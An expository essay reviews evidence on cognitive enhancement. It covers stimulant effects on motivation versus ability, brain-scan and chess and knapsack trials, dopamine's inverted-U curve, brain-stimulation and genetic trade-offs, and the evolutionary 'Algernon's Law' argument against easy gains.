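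The students rated attention highest, at 6.3, followed by energy, alertness and motivation, all at about 6.2. Enjoyment of the task scored 5.4, memory 5.2, intelligence just under 5, abstract thinking 4.8 and creativity 4.5. On average they rated the seven motivational items only about 0.3 points above the seven cognitive ones, and this difference depends on which items are on the list. Removing abstract thinking and creativity, for example, would have closed most of the gap. The near tie between attention and energy does not depend on the choice of items.

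The sample was small, and ten of the 40 participants had used a stimulant only once. All 40 rated it from memory. But Ilieva and Farah describe similar findings from longer interviews by Vrecko, who talked to 24 current and former students about using Adderall for academic work. One said that it doesn't necessarily make you smarter, and that its main benefit is "I don't mind doing work."

Experiments support this account. In one placebo-controlled study, people chose between an easy task for a small reward and the tedious task of pressing a button many times with the little finger for a larger one. They chose the tedious task more often on amphetamine, especially when the reward was uncertain. In another study, people found a mathematical task more interesting on methylphenidate, and the drug released more dopamine when they did the task than when they didn't.

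### Brain scans and school grades

A large brain-scan study suggests that stimulants act mainly on wakefulness and reward. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which enrolled 11,875 American children aged 8 to 11. Of the 5,795 children who had complete data and had kept still enough in the scanner, 337 had taken a prescribed stimulant on the morning of the scan.

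The children lay in the scanner without doing a task. Kay and colleagues divided each brain into 394 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, a measure called functional connectivity. They then compared children who had taken a stimulant with those who had not, adjusting for sleep, head movement, age, sex, family circumstances and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

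The largest differences were in regions that control movement and process sound. Connectivity within these regions is normally lower when people are awake than when they are asleep, and it was also lower in the children on stimulants. Their motor regions were more strongly connected to two networks that help people anticipate rewards and remember how to get them. Kay and colleagues found no significant differences in the brain's attention networks or in the main network for mental control.

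The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer (the two maps correlated at .58). Children who slept less showed a different pattern of connectivity from those who slept more, but only among children who had not taken a stimulant.

Two checks suggest that the tablet was responsible. Seventy-six children who had a prescription but had not taken the drug in the previous day showed no significant differences from children without a prescription. Neither did 291 children who had taken a common allergy medicine.

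Kay and colleagues also analysed data from a drug trial in which five healthy adults were scanned for two to three hours off stimulants and for up to an hour on 40 mg of methylphenidate. The two main changes appeared again: lower connectivity within motor regions and higher connectivity between them and the reward-related networks. Each adult was compared with themselves, so differences between people who take stimulants and people who don't cannot explain the result. But the sample was very small, and the comparison scans involved no placebo, so the volunteers might have been more alert because they knew they had taken a drug.

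The scans give good evidence that stimulants do not act mainly on the attention networks, but weaker evidence that stimulants have no effect on them. The study was large enough to detect effects of 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.89 reported in an earlier study of 24 people. However, the statistical method tested whether each network had changed more than the brain as a whole, so a change in the attention networks that was no larger than average would not have counted.

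The study also compared school grades and test scores. Children with ADHD did better if they took a stimulant. Among children who slept too little, those who took a stimulant got better grades, about as good as those of well-rested children. Among well-rested children without ADHD, those who took a stimulant responded about 100 milliseconds faster, but their grades, cognitive test scores and accuracy on a working memory task were not significantly better.

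These results are too imprecise to show that stimulants only repair deficits. The estimated benefit to grades was about a quarter of a letter grade, which was not statistically significant (p = .15). The estimated benefit on the general cognitive tests was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was about 0.6 standard deviations (equivalent to 9 IQ points) in either direction.

The comparison group is also a problem. Only 18 per cent of the children on stimulants met the study's strict criteria for ADHD, but 75 per cent met looser criteria that included past and unspecified cases. This means that roughly 70 per cent of the stimulant users whom the analysis treated as not having ADHD had some form or history of it. If the drug had raised these children from below average to average, they would look the same as healthy children whom it had not helped.

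Parents and doctors, not researchers, decided who took a stimulant, and the study had no data on doses. Parents reported the children's grades and hours of sleep. Grades build up over months, so they can reflect a child's usual medication but not the tablet taken on the morning of the scan.

### The methamphetamine study

A placebo-controlled experiment from the same year did find changes in connectivity related to attention. In the preprint *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal*, Lyu, Corriveau and colleagues (2025) gave healthy adults 20 mg of methamphetamine, which doctors can prescribe for ADHD, and a placebo on different days. Participants watched pictures fade into one another for ten minutes, pressing a button for each city but not for the occasional mountain. They did better on the drug, whether they had started out good or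 bad at the task. In separate scanning sessions, the drug strengthened connections that earlier research had linked to good sustained attention and weakened those linked to poor attention.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used "attention network" to mean different things. Kay and colleagues looked at established brain systems that direct attention, while Lyu and colleagues looked at a set of connections across the whole brain that earlier researchers had chosen because they predicted performance on this kind of task. Those connections could easily reflect wakefulness, since drowsy people do badly at watching pictures for ten minutes.

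Lyu and colleagues' other results suggest that it did. They trained a program to tell the drug scans from the placebo scans, and it was right 84 per cent of the time. The connections it relied on most overlapped with a network linked to arousal, but not significantly with the attention connections. People whose attention connections changed more did not improve more at the task, although testing and scanning people on different days may have hidden a relationship. Like Kay and colleagues, they found weaker connectivity within motor regions on the drug.

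People's attention did still improve on the task, in the ordinary sense that they missed less. This is most likely because they were more awake, and someone who has to watch a screen all night may not care which brain network is responsible.

### Whether drive counts as ability

Ilieva and Farah distinguish between lacking the ability to solve a puzzle and lacking the motivation to keep trying. Kay and colleagues argue that stimulants mainly affect motivation. In their view, a restless child who keeps leaving his maths homework may be looking for something more rewarding, and a stimulant keeps him at his desk by making the maths seem more worthwhile. Scans of children lying still cannot directly test this hypothesis about motives, but it fits the experiments on effort and interest.

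If they are right, the drug lets people use more of the ability they already have. It should help most with tedious work and least with work a person already finds absorbing. A mathematician who thinks about her problem in the shower and at dinner has little motivation left to gain, and more motivation would not give her an idea she lacks. The gain is superficial in that a person's work may improve while their ability stays the same.

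The reply is that people also need to get things done, which often depends on persistence. Laboratory tests are badly suited to showing this because they are short and volunteers usually get the same payment however well they do, so extra drive has little chance to change the score. In the paper-folding experiment, a cash prize made people report more effort without raising their scores, which suggests that a purely motivational drug would look useless on a three-minute test. The same drug might still help with a dissertation, which takes months and which many able students never finish.

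How much persistence helps depends on the problem. Suppose a programmer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a bug in each hour she searches. Her chance of finding it is 34 per cent if she gives up after four hours, and 47 per cent if a drug keeps her going for six. To do as well in four hours, she would have to be almost 50 per cent better at finding bugs, with a chance of nearly 15 per cent an hour. But if the bug is in a part of the system she doesn't understand, her hourly chance may be close to zero and the extra two hours wasted. The figures also hold only if her fifth and sixth hours are as productive as her first, and a drug that increases effort can lower its quality.

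So a motivational gain isn't cosmetic when effort limits the result. The programmer finds measurably more bugs. But the gain isn't general, even if it helps with many kinds of work, because the common factor hasn't risen. A deadline or a bonus might also have kept her searching for the same two hours. If so, the tablet has replaced an incentive, which may be valuable to someone who works alone and has no deadline.

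Weyandt and colleagues cite research linking taking stimulants without a prescription to worse academic performance at university, although any added persistence might be expected to improve grades. This correlation doesn't show that the drugs lower grades, because students who are already struggling have more reason to try them. Ilieva and Farah note that users also have higher rates of depression and anxiety, which could lower their marks and make a drug that improves mood more attractive.

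A tablet could raise a student's grade average from 2.8 to 2.9 and still leave her below classmates who take nothing and average 3.2. Comparing users with non-users would then make the drug look harmful even though it had helped her slightly. Comparing each student's grades before and after starting the drug would remove fixed differences between students, but students may start in a term when their work is going badly or when they have decided to take it more seriously. A trial that randomly assigned the drug for a whole term would avoid both problems, and it could measure finished work as well as marks.

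## Gains that cost something else

A drug that keeps a programmer at her desk for two more hours is less useful if it also makes her search more haphazard. The drug would then involve a mental trade-off, improving one mental function while making another worse. Ordinary side effects are different. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a German review of doping in chess, lists a fast heartbeat, high blood pressure and sleeplessness as typical side effects of stimulants. These can be serious, but they don't show whether a person on the drug thinks better in every way or only in some.

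Sleeplessness is a borderline case, because a bad night harms memory the next day. One useful test is whether the harm can be avoided without losing the gain. The student could take her tablet in the morning and sleep at night. But if she concentrates better because she ignores whatever seems irrelevant, she will also ignore the occasional detail that should have changed her mind. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (Colzato, Hommel and Beste, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between persistence and flexibility.

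### The knapsack experiment

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 to solve knapsack problems. Each problem offers ten or twelve items with different weights and values, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The obvious method, taking the items with the most value per kilogram first, often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth £12 and two 5 kg items worth £9 each. The 6 kg item has the best value per kilogram but leaves no room for another item, while the two 5 kg items fit together and are worth £18.

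Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, too many to try one by one, so people need a systematic method. Bowman and colleagues argue that many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery round, are hard in the same way, unlike the simple tests in earlier drug trials.

The participants came four times, at least a week apart. They took a different treatment at each visit, double-blind and in varied order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Ninety minutes later they attempted eight puzzles twice each, with four minutes per attempt, and almost never ran out of time. The screen showed the running totals, so the task required little arithmetic. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from placebo.

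| Change from placebo, per attempt | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent (seconds) | +29.1* | +18.8* | +9.1 |
| Items moved in or out | +6.1* | +7.2* | +1.9 |
| Value gained per move | lower* | lower* | lower* |

The extra work did not improve participants' results. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that (p = .11). The average value of their knapsacks fell significantly (p = .02), but the drop was tiny, apparently about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value.

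Bowman and colleagues treat value gained per move as the quality of a person's effort, and their main result is that it fell. Part of that fall follows arithmetically from making more moves. Someone who reaches 95 per cent of the best value in 20 moves gains 4.75 points per move. If she takes 27 moves to reach the same value, she gains only 3.5. A careful person who takes items out to check an alternative and then puts them back will look unproductive on this measure.

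The first full knapsack people packed, before any rechecking, gives better evidence that the drugs impaired thinking. It shared fewer items with the best solution when people were on the drugs (p = .003). People usually pack this first knapsack by choosing the items with the highest value per kilogram, so the drugs seem to have made them less systematic from the start.

### Did the best performers fall furthest?

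The paper reports that participants who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between participants' results on placebo and on the drug was −.43 for methylphenidate, −.55 for modafinil and −.21 for dextroamphetamine.

Regression to the mean is a rival explanation. The top scorers on any one day include people who were lucky that day, and their luck is unlikely to repeat. Suppose half the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people and half reflects luck. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the placebo day should then score only half a standard deviation above average on another day, whatever she takes.

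Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because they randomised the order of the sessions, but that doesn't rule it out. Randomising the order stops practice from favouring the drug or the placebo, but chance affects the placebo score whether the placebo day comes first or last.

Regression to the mean still can't explain a true reversal, because it moves the best performers back towards the average, not below it. Even if scores were pure luck, the correlation between placebo and drug scores would be zero, so −.43 would need another cause.

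However, the correlations may be misleading. Bowman and colleagues say their statistical model estimates each person's average productivity and the drugs' effect on that person. If the published figures relate productivity on placebo to the *change* on a drug, they show only that good performers lost more, and those people could still have been above average on the drug. Luck can easily produce that pattern, because a lucky placebo day raises the placebo score and makes the apparent fall larger by the same amount. If half the variation in scores is luck, the correlation between the placebo score and the change would be −.5 even if the drug did nothing.

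Participants who did relatively well on dextroamphetamine also tended to do badly on methylphenidate, which is strange on either reading because the two drugs act in much the same way. Standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time did not predict whom the drugs would help or harm. There is reasonable evidence that the drugs made participants waste effort on average, but only weak evidence that they turned the best performers into the worst.

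A trial can avoid the problem by ranking people on one drug-free day and comparing their performance on the drug with a second drug-free day. Ilieva and colleagues did this in their amphetamine trial.

### Slower chess

Chess players who think longer risk running out of time. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, double-blind. Each day the men played twenty 15-minute games against a program adjusted to their strength. According to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, the players averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs, against 7 minutes 17 seconds on placebo. They also lost more games on the drugs by running out of time.

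Across all 3,059 chess games, the drugs did not significantly improve results. When Franke and colleagues excluded games lost on time, players scored significantly better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo in the remaining 2,876. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compares the gain to playing white in every game, which improves the chance of winning by about 5 per cent.

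But leaving out games lost on time removes more losses from the drug days than from the placebo days. Suppose a player scores 50 points from 100 games in both conditions, but loses two games on time on placebo and eight on the drug. Without those games, his score is 51 per cent on placebo (50 out of 98) and 54 per cent on the drug (50 out of 92). He seems to have improved by 3 percentage points without playing any better. These numbers are invented, but the researchers excluded about 6 per cent of all games, so a bias of this size is plausible.

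One argument for the exclusion is that a player who runs out of time in a winning position has chosen good moves but managed his clock badly. Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they adjusted for game length. But the drugs changed game length too, so this adjustment can itself introduce bias.

The result for all games does not rule out a benefit. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (Mihailov and Savulescu, 2018) reports that average scores on all three substances were 3 to 4 percentage points above placebo. With about 765 games in each condition, the margin of error is roughly 4 or 5 points, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 3 to 4 points.

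Even if the players did improve, they may not have thought any better in a given minute. Inverse's *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* quotes Franke and colleagues as saying that the drugs make players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, rather than improving their thinking "per time unit". Mihailov and Savulescu agree, and suggest that the drugs restrained the urge to reply quickly. Such restraint would help amateurs like the men in the trial more than professionals, who already know when to slow down. Researchers could test the idea by having a strong chess program grade the moves and comparing those that took equally long.

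Thinking longer could badly hurt a player with three minutes for the whole game, but it wouldn't hurt someone who plays by post and has days for each move. In the knapsack experiment, people had plenty of time, and the extra thinking still gained them nothing.

### Dopamine and the inverted U

Working memory seems to need a moderate amount of dopamine. Too little makes it hard to hold information in mind, and too much is also disruptive, so performance plotted against dopamine forms an upside-down U. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* describes this pattern in the brain activity of monkeys during memory tasks.

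The curve explains how one drug could help some people and harm others. Suppose that

performance = 100 − (dopamine − 10)²

with dopamine in arbitrary units, and that a drug adds 4 units to everyone.

| Person | Dopamine before and after | Performance before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 → 9 | 75 → 99 | +24 |
| B | 8 → 12 | 96 → 96 | 0 |
| C | 11 → 15 | 99 → 75 | −24 |
| D | 15 → 19 | 75 → 19 | −56 |

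At this dose, the change is 8 × (8 − starting dopamine). People who start below 8 improve and those who start above it get worse, a pattern called baseline dependence. The average effect in a trial of A, B and C would be zero, although the drug strongly affected two of them. A smaller dose would raise the dividing line, so someone who starts at 9 would gain from 1 unit but lose from 4.

A and D both score 75 without the drug, but taking it helps A and badly harms D. A low score therefore does not guarantee a benefit. The drug will help low scorers as a group only if most of them have too little dopamine rather than too much.

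Some evidence fits the model. Colzato and colleagues describe a brainstorming study in which people who blinked at a medium rate, a rough sign of medium dopamine, did best. Putting people in a good mood, which probably raises dopamine, helped those who blinked least but not those in the middle. According to Mihailov and Savulescu, many studies found that methylphenidate improved working memory in low performers and impaired it in high performers. Regression to the mean can produce this pattern if a study ranks people by the same baseline score it uses to measure change.

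The biology is more complicated than the curve suggests. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* notes that the evidence linking people's working memory to their capacity to make dopamine comes from two small brain-scan studies. In rats, blocking one type of dopamine receptor throughout the body impaired performance on a memory task, but blocking it only in the prefrontal cortex did not. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* cites this as a reason for caution about where in the brain such drugs act, and argues for a family of curves instead of a single inverted U.

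If different mental functions have different curves, a drug can also improve one function while impairing another in the same person. *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* summarises a review by Cools and colleagues, who concluded that the best dopamine level depends on the function, with a balance between mental stability and flexibility. Suppose focus peaks at 10 units, as before, and flexibility peaks at 6. For someone who starts at 6, the drug raises focus from 84 to 100 but lowers flexibility from 100 to 84. For someone who starts at 2, both functions improve, with focus rising from 36 to 84 and flexibility from 84 to 100.

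### Electrical stimulation and new number symbols

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make a region of the brain more or less excitable. In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement*, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) looked for mental side effects, noting that other researchers had mostly worked on improving the method or checking for physical ones.

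Over six days, 19 young adults learned invented symbols for numbers, such as a cylinder for five, by trial and error. One group received electrical current over the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the head that is important for processing numbers. A second group received it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and a third received a sham treatment. Parietal stimulation helped people learn the symbols but made their use of them less automatic, while prefrontal stimulation did the reverse.

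Automatic use means grasping a symbol's value without trying to, as a literate adult can't help reading a word. In a standard test, people judge which of two symbols is physically larger. Those who take in the values automatically slow down when the larger symbol stands for the smaller number. A person with "impaired" automaticity is harder to distract on this test, but she is at a disadvantage if she later has to do sums with the symbols and must stop to work out what each one means.

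With only about six people in each group, a difference has to reach about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the measured effects are probably larger than the true ones. The loss may also depend on how the researchers arranged the electrodes. An earlier paper by Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, found that parietal stimulation could improve or impair automatic number processing, depending on the direction of the current.

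Colzato and colleagues cite other stimulation studies that found similar trade-offs in mental calculation, spatial attention, memory and switching between rules. These studies make the general pattern more believable, but they tested different things rather than repeating the experiment with the symbols. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, a 2022 systematic review, relies on the 2013 experiment when it discusses cognitive impairments from stimulation, and recommends that researchers use more varied tasks to detect them.

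More recently, *Anodal High definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reported that stimulating a parietal area on the left side of the brain made people faster at mental arithmetic. Neither stimulating the matching area on the right nor a sham treatment had this effect. This is evidence of a narrow gain, but to find a trade-off, researchers would also have to test something the current might have made worse.

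### Mice that learned better and hurt for longer

In mice, researchers can trace a trade-off to a particular molecule. The NMDA receptor, a channel on nerve cells, helps strengthen connections between cells that are active at the same time, which is part of how memories form. One of its components, NR2B, keeps the channel open for longer and is more plentiful in young animals. Tang and colleagues (1999) bred mice that made extra NR2B in the forebrain, which did better than ordinary mice on several tests of learning and memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues later improved memory in rats in the same way (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

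*Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that the mice with extra NR2B were also more prone to lasting pain. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, they reacted more strongly than ordinary mice in the last phase of the response. After an injection that causes longer inflammation, they were more sensitive to touch one day and three days later. Their reactions to brief pain were normal.

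This is a different kind of harm from a raised pulse, because memory and lasting pain seem to share some of the same mechanisms. In ordinary animals, inflammation increases NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, and drugs that block NR2B there reduce the animals' sensitivity to pain. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Persistent Nociceptive Behavior in Rats with Learning Impairment*, found that rats whose learning they had impaired developed less lasting pain, although their initial pain threshold was unchanged.

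But a change confined to the hippocampus, which is central to memory, might improve memory without increasing pain. The mice had extra NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex as well.

Other genetic changes have made memories harder to revise. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice that made extra AC1, an enzyme involved in memory. They were better at recognising objects, but slower to stop fearing a place that had become safe. Losing a fear like this is a form of learning, and a mouse that keeps avoiding a safe place may miss food there.

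### Luria's mnemonist

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Russian journalist whose editor noticed that he never took notes and sent him to the psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria studied him for about thirty years and called him "S." in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). He found no clear limit to the number of words or digits S. could recall, and S. could still repeat some lists more than fifteen years later. S. turned each item into an image and placed it along a street he knew. When he missed an item, it was often because he had put its image somewhere hard to see, such as an egg against a white wall.

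Luria also described serious difficulties. S. had trouble recognising faces because they changed with every expression. Each word in a story called up an image, and the images obscured the meaning, especially in poetry and abstract argument. He once memorised a table of numbers as a series of pictures without noticing that its rows followed a simple pattern (1, 2, 3, 4, then 2, 3, 4, 5). Old lists came back when he didn't want them, and he tried to forget them by writing them down and burning the paper.

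Giving someone a memory like this would be an enhancement under Bostrom and Sandberg's definition. Whether it would make the person more capable depends on what she needs to do. It was valuable to S., who earned a living by performing feats of memory on stage. It might be a handicap for a scientist, who has to ignore most of the differences between a hundred observations to find what they have in common.

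Still, S. is weak evidence that excellent memory harms thinking. He was one man, and nobody could compare his thinking with and without his exceptional memory. His vivid images may have caused both his memory and his difficulties. If so, someone whose brain stored ordinary memories more reliably might have none of his problems.

### Does every gain have a cost?

Cohen Kadosh drew a general lesson from the experiment with the number symbols. "We can’t ask for everything without paying a price," he told MIT Technology Review (2013). Colzato and colleagues go further, suggesting that the brain may be a zero-sum system, in which a gain for one function means a loss for another. They appeal to game theory, but game theory also covers games in which every player gains, so evidence still has to show whether the brain is zero-sum.

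They also argue that the brain has limited capacity, so improving one function must take something from another. This follows only if the brain already uses all its capacity well, which a drowsy or distracted brain doesn't. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. The opposite would be true if everyone had the same fixed capacity and mental functions competed for it, so the simplest version of the argument is wrong. But people may differ in their total capacity, so functions could still compete within each brain.

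The pooled drug trials allow a more direct check. Colzato and colleagues believe that methylphenidate makes people more persistent and less flexible. If so, people taking it should be worse at switching between tasks, but Roberts and colleagues found almost no average effect on switching. Repantis and colleagues also found no significant losses in their trial of three stimulants. These averages could still conceal losses if some people improve while others get worse, as the inverted U implies.

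Trade-offs may also be overrepresented in published research, because a treatment that improves one ability and damages another makes a more interesting paper than one that only improves something. Chance can produce apparent trade-offs too. If researchers run 20 independent tests of a treatment with no effect, they have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one significant gain and at least one significant loss.

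The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because many studies never look for losses. Colzato and colleagues point out that a loss may be too small to detect or may affect a function that nobody tested. That is a good reason to test more functions, but it can't support the rule that every gain brings a loss, because it could be used to dismiss any failure to find one.

Some harms depend on how people use a treatment. Colzato and colleagues note that Valium impairs memory when people take it before learning something but improves it when they take it afterwards. A person who knew this could get the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

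A narrower rule is easier to defend. When a treatment works by shifting a balance, such as the one between speed and care or between focus and openness to new information, a gain on one side is likely to bring a loss on the other. The size of the loss will depend on the dose and on where the person started. When a treatment corrects a shortage, there is much less reason to expect a loss. Researchers running a trial should therefore name the function most likely to suffer before they start, and test it as thoroughly as the one they hope to improve.

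## The evolutionary argument that easy gains have a price

Researchers found the losses described above one experiment at a time, but an evolutionary argument gives reason to expect such losses even without experiments. According to this argument, if a simple change to the brain made people much cleverer without any drawbacks, natural selection would already have produced it.

In *Algernon's Law*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), who later became known for his warnings about AI, wrote, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgeons greatly increase the intelligence of a mouse, Algernon, and then of a man, and both later lose what they gained. The evolutionary disadvantage in Yudkowsky's law is instead having fewer surviving descendants, which could happen to a person without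 making them feel any worse.

Yudkowsky offered the law as a rule of thumb for people who planned to alter brains, and said that it had exceptions. Six months later, Yudkowsky (1997) explained in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* that he had published it because he was afraid someone would run a current through their frontal cortex and expect to become superhuman.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took up the idea in an essay about smart drugs, listed on his website as "The Algernon Argument" and dated 2010. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued for it in a 2011 academic article, "Why Aren't We Smarter Already?", and returned to the subject in a book chapter, "The evolutionary limits to neuroenhancement" (Hertwig and Hills, 2017).

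### The steps

*What is Algernon's Law?* describes the law as frustrating to discuss because some people treat it as strict and others as a loose guideline. The full argument has five steps.

1. Greater intelligence helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Random mutation could have produced any simple change to the brain.
3. When a change raised fitness (roughly, the number of surviving descendants), natural selection spread it.
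4. So any simple change that people don't already have would lower their fitness.
5. Whatever lowers our fitness is bad for us.

Step 5 of the argument concludes that simple enhancements are bad for us. Yudkowsky's law stops at step 4, and he rejects step 5. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) describes a common version that begins with the claim that higher cognitive performance is "better" and ends by dismissing research on smart drugs. That version works only if "better" means better for leaving descendants, but people who want the drugs usually mean better for themselves.

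Step 4 is also too strong. A comment on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* makes the more careful claim that a change evolution could have made, but didn't, is either neutral or harmful for fitness. A neutral change need not have a downside.

### Did selection have the chance?

The human brain grew quickly by evolutionary standards even though it uses a lot of energy, so larger brains probably helped people to leave descendants. But beyond some level, more intelligence may not have helped. A hunter who already tracked animals well might have gained little from being able to prove theorems. If so, the fact that people didn't evolve to be cleverer is not evidence of a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children, so intelligence can be valuable to a person even when selection doesn't favour it.

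The second step depends on what counts as simple. A drug that raises the level of a chemical the brain already makes does something that mutation can also do, for example by duplicating a gene. By contrast, humans never evolved the ability to make penicillin, which has saved a great many lives. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that it is not enough to show that evolution lacked a particular tool, because it might have produced the same effect in another way. For example, the human body can't make caffeine, but caffeine works mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy, and a mutation could have had a similar effect by producing fewer receptors.

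Even a helpful mutation needs time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg say that one with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it. They call the mutation recessive, but their figure is right only if a single copy helps. A recessive mutation helps only people who inherit two copies, and almost nobody does while it is rare, so it would take about ten million generations.

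Most helpful mutations disappear by chance before they can spread. One with a 0.1 per cent advantage has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of surviving its early generations, so it has to arise about 500 times before it spreads. Suppose the ancestral population was equivalent to 10,000 breeding adults, with 20,000 copies of each gene between them, and the right mutation occurs once in 100 million copies. It will arise about once every 5,000 generations and take about 2.5 million generations to spread. If any of 1,000 different mutations would have the same effect, the wait falls to 2,500 generations. The evolutionary argument is therefore much stronger against a drug that raises or lowers the level of an existing chemical, since many mutations could do the same, than against a precise change to one gene.

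But there is a strong reply to this for me-too changes of this kind. People already differ in intelligence, partly for genetic reasons, so selection doesn't need new mutations to raise it. Suppose that half the variation is inherited, and that people who become parents average just 0.15 IQ points above the rest of their generation. The average would then rise by 0.075 points per generation, which is 30 points in 10,000 years and 600 points in 200,000 years. Nothing like that can have happened, so something must have limited the rise. Selection for intelligence may have been weaker or less steady than this, new harmful mutations may have cancelled the gains, or more intelligence may have had drawbacks. Only the last explanation implies that an enhancement would have drawbacks too.

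### Why there might be a price

Hills and Hertwig point out that many tasks require people to decide how long to persist with one thing before trying another. Their model can be put in terms of picking berries. Suppose a person has gathered 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the fruit on a bush after t minutes, and walking to the next bush takes 5 minutes. Her average harvest per minute is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

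If she leaves each bush after 1 minute, she gathers 0.075 of a bush per minute. Staying for 3 minutes raises her rate to 0.104, close to the maximum, but staying for 10 lowers it to 0.067. Her rate therefore follows an inverted U as persistence increases, like the dopamine curve. A drug that made people more persistent would help someone who gives up after 1 minute and harm someone who already stays for 3.

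The evolutionary argument is a good account of settings, such as how persistent or cautious to be, but a poor one of capacities, such as how fast someone can pick fruit. A faster picker gets more fruit however long she stays at each bush.

Improving one ability may also weaken another. Suppose two abilities share 10 units of a brain resource, and each ability's score is the square root of its share. With 5 units each, both score 2.24. Moving 2 units from the second to the first raises the first score by 0.41 but lowers the second by 0.50. If natural selection has already produced the best division, any shift will lose more than it gains.

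Yudkowsky makes a similar point about planning ahead. A planner who considers two options at each step and looks ten steps ahead must examine about 1,000 sequences. Doubling the planner's capacity adds only one more step. Diverting all the neurons from one ability to another might therefore ruin the first and barely improve the second. This is a fair warning about diminishing returns. But one extra step can decide a game of chess, and the example assumes the two abilities compete for the same neurons.

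Hills and Hertwig conclude that a generally enhanced "supermind" is possible but extremely unlikely, but their examples don't support so strong a claim. One is Luria's mnemonist, a single unusual man. Another is that people with good working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore, which could just as well count as good concentration. They also ask why the NMDA receptor change that improved memory in mice isn't found in nature. Part of the answer may be that the mice also had lasting pain. That is a real trade-off, but it doesn't show that every way of improving memory has one.

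### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the argument into a question about each proposed treatment: if it would result in an enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) asks about a "beneficial enhancement" instead. This is clearer, because we wouldn't expect people to have evolved an enhancement that would do them no good.

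They compare evolution to a great engineer, then look for places where the comparison fails. The challenge has three kinds of answer.

The first is changed trade-offs. A change that would have done more harm than good on the African savannah may be beneficial now, because people have new resources or face new demands. In the square-root example, if modern life made the first ability count double, moving 2 units to it would raise the total from 6.71 to 7.02, although the same move used to lower the total.

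Value discordance, the second, means that people want things other than descendants. Contraception, for example, lowers fitness, and people use it for that reason. Someone who gives this answer should be able to say how the treatment would lower fitness. People might accept a drug that made them better at mathematics even if they had fewer children because they were absorbed in their work. If nobody can think of a plausible reason, the hidden drawback could be a serious disease. Yudkowsky adds that the drawback has to be inseparable from the gain, since otherwise evolution could have produced the gain without it.

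The third kind of answer is that evolution faces restrictions that engineers don't. For example, it could not have put silicon chips in the brain. It can also get stuck where every small step makes things worse, even though a large one would help. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this is why people still have an appendix. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may never have been able to shrink it away. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. A beneficial change can also be too recent to have spread to everyone. Many adults still can't digest milk, although selection has favoured that ability in dairy-farming populations for 5,000 to 10,000 years.

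Each answer is an objection to a different part of the five-step argument. The changed trade-offs answer is that a modification lowered fitness in the past but need not do so now. Value discordance is a reason to reject step 5, and evolutionary restrictions are a reason to reject step 2 or 3.

It is easier to explain why evolution hasn't already produced a narrow gain than a general one. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, so selection has had little time to adapt brains to it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve literacy and formal mathematics, perhaps while making people worse at smelling or navigating. Many people would accept that exchange. But the ability to solve unfamiliar problems would have been useful to hunter-gatherers too, so it is harder to explain why they didn't evolve more of it.

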